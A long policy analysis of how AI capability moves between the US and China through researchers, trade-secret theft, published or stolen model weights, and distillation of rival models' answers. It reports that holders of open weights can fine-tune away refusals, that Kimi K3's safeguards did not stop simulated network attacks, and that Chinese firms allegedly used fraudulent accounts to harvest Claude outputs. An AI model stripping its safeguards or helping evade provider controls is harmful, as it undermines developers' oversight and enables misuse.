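Carnegie also reports a ratio of 30 to 1 in the flow of talent toward the United States, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. The ratio compares people with Chinese first degrees who work in America to people with American first degrees who work in China. A Tsinghua graduate who spends five years at Google and goes back to Beijing is therefore counted on neither side. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) uses the ratio to show how few people move to China, despite a new visa for scientists and generous grants. The ratio does show that China attracts few people who began their studies in America, but it provides almost no information about how many Chinese researchers return.

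Journalists have described many individual cases. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes a growing number of AI researchers going back, and *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (South China Morning Post, 2026) names ten people who moved in the first half of the year, including a Nobel laureate and the creator of a plant-identification app. Such lists don't count the people who stayed, so they can't show whether the rate of return has changed.

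### What DeepSeek's authors can and cannot show

DeepSeek is often cited as proof both that China trains its own AI talent and that American universities train it for China. Both claims draw on the same study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025).

They collected the names of all 223 authors of DeepSeek's first five papers and looked them up in OpenAlex, a catalogue that records which institution a researcher gives on each publication. It had institutions for 201 of them:

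- 111, or 55 per cent, had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions.
- 49, or 24 per cent, had at some point had an American affiliation.
- 31 of those 49 had one for a single year, and only nine for five years or more.

A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution added two papers, raising the pool to 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 per cent) had stayed within Chinese institutions and 80 (29.5 per cent) had American ties. The update says that most of the earlier findings have "sharpened", but the team had become slightly less home-grown on these two measures.

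Some of the American ties are probably mistakes. The institutions listed include a children's hospital, several drug companies and ORCID, an organisation that issues identification numbers to researchers. The study also records DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although according to public accounts he studied at Zhejiang University and built his businesses in China. OpenAlex has most likely merged people who share a name, which would make DeepSeek's staff look more international than they are. OpenAlex would also miss any engineer's time at an American company if it produced no publications, which would make the staff look less international. The author lists also include people who labelled data or worked on the business side.

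Even with these problems, the share who never left China is fairly strong evidence that DeepSeek could build a good model with a team trained mostly at home, and that stricter American visas would not have deprived it of most of its staff. DeepSeek also reported that, while training V3, it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint because the error jumped, so the team had evidently learned to manage large runs.

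Zegart and Johnston's data can't show how many Chinese researchers go home after training in the United States, because they looked only at people who had written papers for a Chinese company. They conclude that such researchers "are not retained", and according to the update, most of the 80 with American ties are now in China. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers train in America, 900 stay and 100 go home, and DeepSeek hires twenty of the 100. A study of DeepSeek would find that all twenty had returned, even though 90% of the original group had stayed. To measure the rate of return, a study has to start with everyone who was in the United States and follow them over time, as Sheehan and Zhuang did.

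Even if a third of DeepSeek's authors have American experience, American training may not have contributed a third of its capability. A student who visited for a year may have learned little that wasn't already in print. But the 80 authors with American ties are the most cited in the pool, and they may have taught colleagues who never went abroad. The affiliation data can't be used to determine how much they added.

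Researchers probably carry more capability from China to the United States than the other way. In 2022, 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had graduated from Chinese universities, according to Paulson Institute figures reported by KrASIA. The Economist found that 15 per cent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one Chinese degree and, if a leaked list is accurate, half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China.

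### When a move becomes theft

An employee may take general skill and experience to a new job. Trade secret law protects particular information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to guard. Wu and Yao could lawfully use what they had learned about managing a research team, but the law could have barred them from using a file of Google's training settings.

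Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, moved more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The material described the chips, networks and software that let Google's data centres train large models. The indictment describes how he pasted text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. A young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him at the time, and he later founded one of his own.

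In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called his conduct "a calculated breach of trust". Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on 20 August but upheld the theft counts. He found too little evidence that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government or known that he would. The ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

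Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. In September, Ding received a sentence of 11 months and 29 days (Rosen 2026, *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales*). In October, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). He is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

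The case shows that one engineer could copy a large amount of valuable material over many months without being stopped. It is weaker evidence that China gained much, since there seems to be no public sign of a working system built from the files. A start-up with Google's chip designs would still have needed someone to manufacture the chips. The software and the advice on running a cluster would have been easier to use.

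The other well-known case is between American companies. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A court temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. xAI also sued OpenAI, but in February 2026 a judge dismissed that complaint, with permission to amend it, because xAI had not alleged enough wrongdoing by OpenAI itself. The court could restrain Li quickly because he and his new employer were in California. The order would have been much harder to enforce if he had been joining a company in Beijing.

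Theft is hard to measure because the known cases involve people whose employers caught them. A careful thief would copy less than Ding did, and someone who memorises the ten most important settings of a training run may leave no evidence.

### Which policies could slow the transfer?

US law can treat sharing technology with a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in its own office, this counts as a "deemed export" to China, and the company may need a licence. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents of the United States, published information or most basic research that a university intends to publish.

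For AI, the rule mainly affects chip companies, because the control lists cover the technology for designing and making advanced chips but not most knowledge about training language models. Officials could add training methods to the lists, but they would need definitions precise enough for companies to follow, and those definitions might be out of date within a year. Licence requirements would also delay work at American laboratories, which employ many foreign researchers.

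Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if the work involves no American technology. Many left such jobs when the rule came out. No equivalent rule covers training commercial AI models, so an American may generally take a job working on ByteDance's models.

Visa policy reaches many more people. A 2020 presidential order bars Chinese graduate students and researchers whom officials link to institutions supporting China's military. Stan reports that the Trump administration introduced a $100,000 charge for many new H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, in September 2025 and has since proposed a fee of $103,265. A frontier laboratory can easily pay that for someone it wants, but a university or small start-up often can't, so the fee mostly limits hiring at institutions with fewer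 secrets to lose.

Research security checks require scientists with federal grants to disclose their foreign jobs and funding. They can reveal a professor's undeclared post in China, which matters if the post comes with obligations to share results. They don't cover private laboratories that take no federal money, where most frontier methods are. They have also done harm. The Justice Department brought a series of prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed, as Sheehan and Zhuang recount. In a 2021 survey they cite, 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they had felt racially profiled by the US government.

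A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a competitor for a set time. A one-year clause would make a departing engineer's methods less valuable, since at the Epoch AI rate they would then need about 2.8 times as much compute as the current best, but it would do little about tacit knowledge. California, where most of the leading laboratories are, won't enforce such clauses, and an American court would struggle to enforce one in Beijing. A national law allowing them would therefore mostly slow moves between American companies. Chinese law permits clauses of up to two years if the employer pays compensation. Chinese AI and chip companies are also giving engineers shares to keep them.

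Beijing also seems to worry about losing people. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. Officials also reportedly stopped the founders of Manus from leaving the country while they reviewed its sale to Meta. The government has published no general rule, so the number of people affected is unknown. These limits make it harder for American companies to recruit from China. They may also discourage some Chinese researchers abroad from returning, for fear of losing their passports.

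### Does keeping researchers out help the rival?

The main objection to visa limits is that a researcher who can't work in the United States will use the same skill in China. The Hoover Institution makes this argument about students, warning that restrictions could speed up China's own development of talent. Critics' favourite historical example is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California who lost his security clearance in 1950, left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme. His case alone doesn't establish a pattern.

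Suppose the United States can admit 100 Chinese doctoral students or keep them out. Let *r* be the share who would stay in America after training, and *k* the proportion by which American training raises a researcher's value to an employer. If the United States admits them, China gets the equivalent of 100 × (1 − *r*) × (1 + *k*) researchers trained at home. If it keeps them out and they all stay in China, China gets 100. Keeping them out hurts China only if

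(1 − *r*) × (1 + *k*) > 1.

At the historical rate of *r* = 0.9, American training would have to make a researcher more than ten times as valuable, which is implausible for a doctorate. If only half stayed, it would have to make a researcher more than twice as valuable, which is harder to rule out. The calculation also leaves out what America gains from those who stay.

So the argument for openness depends heavily on the stay rate, which nobody yet knows for students who arrived after 2020. The argument also assumes that those turned away would work in China, but some would go to other countries. Singapore's two leading universities have risen into the top 20 institutions in Carnegie's study, although a researcher there can still work with Chinese companies.

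Carnegie's figures give a rough ceiling on how many researchers visa limits have kept in China. It traced 10,280 authors, of whom 57 per cent had Chinese first degrees. If the share of these working in China had stayed at its 2022 level,

(0.69 − 0.57) × 0.57 × 10,280 ≈ 700

fewer of them would have been there in 2025. Better jobs in China account for some of the 700, perhaps most. Damien Ma, one of the study's authors, has called for the United States to revoke the 2020 order. That would help at the margin, but it would not bring back the time when most of China's best graduates went abroad.

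Researchers who work at a frontier laboratory are a different case. They may already know unpublished methods worth far more to a competitor than a doctorate, at least for a year or two. If a visa problem forces them out of the country, that knowledge leaves with them. The United States would do better to speed up their permanent residence. Limits on how many green cards can go to people born in any one country leave Chinese applicants waiting for years, even when an American company wants to keep them. In 2022 the House passed an exemption for people with science and engineering doctorates, but Congress dropped it from the final law.

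Laboratories can reduce the risk from the few who leave by giving employees access only to the code and results they need for their jobs, and by watching for bulk copying. These measures would have made Ding's theft harder whatever his nationality. Restricting access also slows research, because people who can't see each other's work repeat each other's mistakes.

Tighter borders may mostly stop students and mid-career engineers, since leading researchers and founders can usually find a way across. "What stops moving is the tacit layer", Li, an analyst at RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, said in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026). If Li is right, tighter borders would deprive Chinese companies of some practical experience from American laboratories, and deprive those laboratories of many of the people they now rely on.

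## What is handed over when model weights are licensed, published or stolen?

Model weights are easier to move than an engineer's experience, because they are files and a copy works as well as the original. Whoever gets the right files has a finished model, even without knowing how its developer made it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that a laboratory's methods are spread across code, documents, experiments and people's heads.

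### What the holder can do with the files

Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it where its developer can't see the questions. They can also fine-tune it, or train it a little further on new examples. A hospital might do this to get better answers about X-rays, and someone else might do it to stop the model refusing dangerous requests. Researchers who have the weights can also study the model's inner workings, which they can't do if they can only use it over the internet.

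Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI published on 27 July 2026, gives an idea of the hardware involved. It has about 2.78 trillion weights, and AMD (2026) puts the files at 1.56 terabytes. The average weight therefore takes up

1.56 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ (2.78 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.5 bits,

because Moonshot trained the model to work with most of its weights stored at only four bits.

To run K3 at a useful speed, a company has to fit all the weights into the fast memory of its chips. The model uses only a small part of its network for each piece of text, but different pieces need different parts, so nothing can be left out. AMD ran it on one server with eight MI355X chips, each with 288 gigabytes of memory. The weights filled about two thirds of that memory, and one very long conversation would take another 5 per cent. AMD checked the model's answers to school mathematics problems but did not measure its speed. For a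 service with many users, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, according to the cloud company Northflank.

Nvidia's B200 has less memory, so K3 needs 16 of them. ByteDance's cluster of 2,304 B200s in Norway could hold 144 copies of K3. A Chinese company can rent about 333 B200s without passing the threshold in the remote access rule, which would be enough to hold 20 copies.

One server could not train K3's successor. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train an earlier and smaller model, Kimi K2.5. An MI355X performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits. At 40 per cent of that speed, eight of them would need

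5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 7.3 × 10⁸ seconds,

or 23 years, to repeat the older model's training.

The files don't contain the training data either, and Nvidia's page for K3 lists the data's size and collection method as undisclosed. Moonshot did publish a technical report and some of its infrastructure software, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. A competitor could probably learn more about building models from those than from the weights. But the weights save a developer with few chips a great deal of compute, because it can continue training from them instead of starting from random numbers.

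### Four ways to hand over a copy

A developer can license its model to a partner or a government, which then runs it on its own servers. Microsoft has such a licence for OpenAI's models until 2032. In 2025 OpenAI also supplied a reasoning model for Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. A licence limits what the holder may do, but the developer can't easily check how people use a model on a classified network. If the relationship breaks down, the developer has to rely on the holder to delete the files.

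A licensed copy can also leak. In January 2024 a compressed version of a model by the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

A developer that hosts its model in a foreign data centre keeps more control. Its own staff or a trusted cloud company runs the servers, as Microsoft does in the UAE, and local customers receive only the model's outputs. The operator can encrypt the weights and delete them when it leaves. The host state still controls the land and power supply and could seize the servers, so the developer depends on encryption to protect the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) accepted that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

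A developer that publishes its weights permanently gives up control of the copies, though it can attach licence terms, as Moonshot did to K3. American companies that have published weights include OpenAI, with gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Google, with Gemma 4 in April 2026. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, released the 975-billion-weight Inkling in July 2026, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. In Europe, Mistral published its 675-billion-weight Large 3 in December 2025. The largest releases are Chinese. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* reports that before K3, the largest models from China's industry were DeepSeek's V4-Pro and one from the delivery company Meituan, with 1.6 trillion weights each.

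A thief gets the same files as a licensee, without any of the conditions. There seems to be no confirmed public case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. The files Linwei Ding took from Google described chips and software rather than model weights. But a developer might not notice a theft, because it would still have the original files.

| Route | Who controls the copy | What the developer can still do | Example |
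|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | The partner or government, under a contract | Withhold updates, sue, demand deletion | OpenAI's model at Los Alamos |
| Foreign hosting | The developer or its cloud partner | Close accounts, delete the files | Microsoft's cloud in the UAE |
| Open publication | Everyone who downloads it | Enforce the licence terms in court | Kimi K3, Inkling, Mistral Large 3 |
| Theft | The thief | Sue or help prosecutors, if it finds out | No confirmed case of a state taking frontier weights |

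### How far behind are open models?

A company that can download a nearly equivalent model has less reason to steal one. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its estimate in October 2025 had been three months.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and checks when closed models first matched an open model's score. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scores 153.5. The uncertainty range for K2.6's score is about 148 to 159, so the lag of any single model is quite uncertain.

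Other tests show a wider gap. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public benchmark questions, which would explain the difference if developers of open models do this more.

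Moonshot AI's K3 seemed to close much of the gap in July. The developer's own summary, *Kimi K3*, reports a score of 67.5 on a software engineering test, compared with 70 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 73 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 did better than both on a web research test, but much worse than Fable 5 on a set of very hard academic questions. In a British and American government exercise, K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven (NIST (2026)).

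The latest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is that in October the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the cyber abilities of closed models from six to seven months earlier. A lag of four to eight months fits most of this evidence. All of it concerns released models, and laboratories may have stronger unreleased ones.

### Weights that flow out of China

Since the best open models are Chinese, a lot of capability now moves from China to the rest of the world. In July 2026, the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, were all open Chinese models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). They came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. The ranking overstates the Chinese share of the whole market, because OpenRouter's customers compare models more than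 most users do and its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly.

The models are good enough for paid work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026) found no Western open model that matched K3 or its older rival GLM-5.2. American hardware companies help customers use these models, and AMD published its instructions for K3 on the day the weights came out.

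An American company that downloads K3 gets a strong model that it can run without sending data to anyone, but it could already buy access to better models at home. The weights are worth more to countries that have no frontier developer and worry about depending on Washington or Beijing, because they can keep a copy whatever either government decides later.

Transfers in the opposite direction also contributed to K3. Moonshot's founder earned his doctorate in the United States, and the company has warned that losing its overseas compute would slow its releases. Some of what American chips and universities contributed to Chinese AI is therefore coming back as free model files, though nobody can say how much.

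### The American control on weights

The United States first put model weights on its export control list in January 2025, under the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Sending such weights to any other country required a licence, though companies based in 18 partner countries, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, could often receive them without one if they met security conditions. BIS would normally refuse a licence for destinations outside those 18. The control also covered closed models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

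It left out a good deal:

- published weights, however much compute had gone into them;
- versions of published models with limited further training, up to 25 per cent of the original compute or 2 × 10²⁵ operations, whichever was higher;
- closed models less capable than the best open one;
- access over the internet to a model that stayed on the developer's servers.

BIS used training compute as a stand-in for capability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. Two models from the summer of 2025 show the weakness of this measure. Grok 4 was trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, well above the threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5 was below it, at 6.6 × 10²⁵ by Epoch AI's rough estimate, yet it scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's index. By April 2026 Kimi K2.6 had overtaken both, so Grok 4 would probably have become exempt as well.

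The control never had practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before the deadline the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The text stayed in the regulations, so companies had to judge the risk of ignoring it. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the government's auditors whether the announcement counted as a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A year later the remote access rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security says "has never been enforced". It also removed classification 4E091, Morrison Foerster confirms.

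General export controls still cover unpublished weights. A developer needs a licence to send them to an embargoed country such as Iran or to most organisations on the Entity List. It also needs one if it knows the user will apply them to weapons of mass destruction or, in China and some other countries, to military intelligence. The Commerce Department can also impose a requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Published weights generally fall outside the export regulations. Trade secret and computer crime laws apply to theft, but are of little use against a thief in a country that won't cooperate.

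### Should governments control weights?

One argument for controlling model weights is that a leak is hard to undo. In 2025 BIS argued that a terrorist group with a copy of an advanced model might keep the model's full abilities permanently, and that anyone with the weights could more easily remove the developer's safeguards. Someone with a copy can also avoid much of the chip controls, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

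NIST tested K3 and concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it access, though the simulated network used in the test had no active defenders. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such operations, according to a passage of the evaluation that Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, quoted in a letter to the Commerce Department.

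But 4E091 would not have covered K3, because Moonshot published it. If Washington forbade American companies to publish strong models, Chinese companies would still publish theirs. BIS also saw benefits in open weights. Small companies had used them to build some of the best translation software, and outside researchers could download models to study their risks. BIS decided that, "for now", these benefits outweighed the dangers. It also noted that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and that no open model was known to have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The best open models still trail the best closed ones, but only by a few months.

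Under the exemption, an American developer could have published a model to the whole world without a licence. If the developer had kept the model closed, it would have needed a licence to send it to even one hospital in Brazil, and BIS would probably have refused the application.

American laboratories have a commercial motive to oppose open models. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that the laboratories were "clearly worried" about open models, and that this was why their chief executives lobbied against them. However, K3's test results came from two governments, not from those laboratories.

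Controlling model weights makes most sense for the best closed models. Few companies have them, and those companies already want to keep the weights secret. If open developers keep up their recent pace, keeping such a model out of China would delay access to similar capability there by perhaps four to eight months. That delay could matter a great deal if the model can find serious software flaws and defenders need time to fix them. A licence requirement would achieve only part of this, because developers rarely want to send their best weights to China anyway and the requirement wouldn't stop theft.

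### Protecting the files from theft

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues gave the industry a common scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report that RAND published in 2024. They identified 38 distinct ways of attacking a developer's weights and defined five security levels by the attackers each should probably stop:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
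| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Most routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Most of those states' top-priority operations |

Developers do not publish where they stand on this scale, as a speaker noted in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI. Anthropic came close in May 2025, when it announced protections meant to stop most attackers other than states and sophisticated insiders, the two groups that matter most for a transfer to China.

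Level 5 is still mostly a plan. A first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in May 2026, with requirements for data centres that could plausibly resist a top-priority state operation. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* argues for a national effort to reach that level. The case for government help is fairly strong, since a company can hardly match a foreign intelligence service alone, and the public would suffer part of the harm from a theft. Every licensed or foreign copy would need the same protection, so a developer that wants Level 5 has a reason to keep few copies.

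The size of the files helps the defenders. A model's answers are short, so a developer can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights, which was one of the measures Anthropic announced. If the limit were 10 megabits a second, a thief would need

1.56 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ 10⁷ ≈ 1.25 million seconds,

or about 14 days, to copy a model of K3's size over the network, instead of about 21 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. Security staff would have two weeks to notice. A busy service needs a higher limit to answer its users, and the limit does nothing against someone who walks out with a drive.

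## Can a developer copy a model by training on its answers?

A developer can keep its model's weights secret, but it sells the model's answers, so customers have to see them. A competitor that collects enough of these answers can train its own model to give similar ones. This is called distillation, and it can transfer some of a model's abilities without anyone copying the weights.

### A thousand hard questions

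Muennighoff and colleagues, a team led from Stanford University, gave a small, clear example in early 2025. They picked 1,000 hard questions, most of them in mathematics, and put each one to a Google Gemini model that wrote out its reasoning before it answered. They then used the questions, reasoning and answers to train Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

The model in training is called the student and the other model the teacher. Given a question and the beginning of the teacher's text, the student assigns a probability *p* to the token (a word or part of a word) that the teacher wrote next. The student's error on that token is

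−ln *p*.

If the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 10 per cent, the error is 2.3. When training raises that probability to 50 per cent, the error falls to 0.7. By the end of training, the student tends to work through a new problem much as the teacher would.

The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven H100-hours. The model's score on a 30-question competition exam rose from 8 correct answers to 15.

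The student did not get Gemini's weights, its training data or the methods of Google's engineers. It also relied on abilities Qwen already had. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the same 1,000 questions did not improve a model with only half a billion weights. A student also doesn't learn to refuse dangerous requests unless its examples include refusals.

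Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that "distillation" originally meant only training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gave to the possible next tokens. An outside customer usually sees only the token the teacher chose, so a student trained on those answers learns less from each one.

A distilled model is a partial copy, and the teacher's developer cannot take it back. Besides training on the teacher's answers, customers can have it write training exercises or grade the student's work, which gives them some of what they need to build their next model.

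### Whose answers may a developer use?

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. They may also distil another company's model if its licence allows it. For example, Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines fine-tuned Inkling partly on text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and that the equivalent use of GPT or Claude is prohibited.

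Breaking a provider's terms is a breach of contract but not necessarily a crime. The Chinese companies now under suspicion allegedly went further and used false identities to reach a service that was closed to them. In *The Distillation Panic* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" because it lumps this conduct together with distillation, a standard technique. He fears the confusion will lead to laws that hurt American companies building on Chinese models.

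### What the American developers report

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the House select committee on China. In it, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work, according to the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also linked some of the accounts involved to DeepSeek employees, according to The News International's *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

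Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave much more detail. It attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, mostly about coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot's 3.4 million also covered data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek's 150,000 focused on reasoning and on having Claude grade answers, and in some DeepSeek asked for inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

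The numbers in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) are far larger. The daily averages below follow from its totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 | Reasoning |
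| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 | Reasoning |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 | Reasoning; cleaning and grading training data |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 | Coding sessions |

Many of these exchanges were not training examples. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented the replies as their own models' work, and kept at least some of them for training. One customer, probably linked to China's military, thought they were using Kimi to analyse surveillance footage. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

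Nobody outside Anthropic can check the counts. For that reason, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the think tank SCSP's companion to its October report, labels Anthropic's earlier figures as allegations. Anthropic also has interests at stake, since it competes with these companies and has long supported export controls, and in June, before its share listing, Osmonbekov (2026) was already asking in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* how well it could defend its lead. But a company about to sell shares gains little by telling investors that rivals can copy its product cheaply. It is therefore easier to believe that large-scale unauthorised use took place than to believe any particular claim about how much it helped.

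The US government has gone further than Anthropic. In a joint advisory in September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy, according to CyberScoop. In July a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Anthropic's September report doesn't support this accusation. In it, Anthropic says Moonshot drew mostly on Opus, a different line of Claude models, and accuses only Z.ai of targeting Fable.

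DeepSeek gave its most specific reply before these accusations were made, when its researchers told the referees of a paper published in Nature in September 2025 that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. They conceded that the web pages in its training data would have included some AI-generated text. China's Commerce Ministry answered the September advisory on behalf of the industry. It called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The charge of a double standard has some basis, since American developers trained their own models on a great deal of text without its owners' consent, but it does not rebut the allegation about false identities.

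ByteDance is missing from Anthropic's lists. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling competitors' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

### How much does it help a strong model?

Independent experiments have mostly used small student models, and their results disagree. When DeepSeek published R1, it reported that a 32-billion-weight Qwen model scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics competition after training on R1's answers, against 47 per cent after reinforcement learning alone. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems itself and the training program rewards the attempts that succeed. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* found that reinforcement learning improved reasoning more than distillation did in students of between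 0.5 and 32 billion weights. The result evidently depends on the training examples and on how well the team runs reinforcement learning.

*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) looks at an earlier stage, when a model first learns from general text. A good teacher reduced the student's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 3 to 6 per cent on eight of twelve test sets, and by more on computer code. Even when the teacher predicted most of the texts worse than the student did, the student improved slightly on nine of the twelve. If that holds for larger models, a developer could get part of the benefit by using its own model as the teacher.

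These mixed results fit Lambert's account in *How distillation is used today*, which says that a stronger model's reasoning is most useful for getting a student model started and adds little once reinforcement learning takes over. A researcher's essay, *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), also accepts that distillation helps but denies that it is the main reason for Chinese progress.

The amount of text gives some idea of its role. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they came to about 300 billion, or 2 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use. A model like Kimi K2.5, which uses about 32 billion weights at a time, would need

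6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10¹¹ ≈ 5.8 × 10²² operations

to learn from all of it, about 1 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for K2.5's whole training. Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, so that chip controls limit it. The training itself is cheap by this estimate. A developer needs far more compute to build a student capable of learning from the answers, and to improve it afterwards by reinforcement learning.

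The Stanford experiment showed that a small amount of text can still matter a lot. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation gave "significant uplift" with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but the report includes no measurements. The White House claimed in April that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer always true, citing the cyber abilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.1.

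To settle the question, someone would have to train the same frontier model twice, once with answers from American models and once without. Only the Chinese developers could do that with their own models, and they have little reason to publish the result.

### Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's new teachers

In November 2026 Reuters reported the first signs that American developers' safeguards against distillation were slowing other developers. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, that month. Two people told Reuters that the model was behind schedule, and one of them partly blamed tougher safeguards against distillation, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime. A person familiar with Moonshot said that safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic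 had slowed Moonshot's work too, and that the company had begun to distil Google's and Meta's models instead. Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond.

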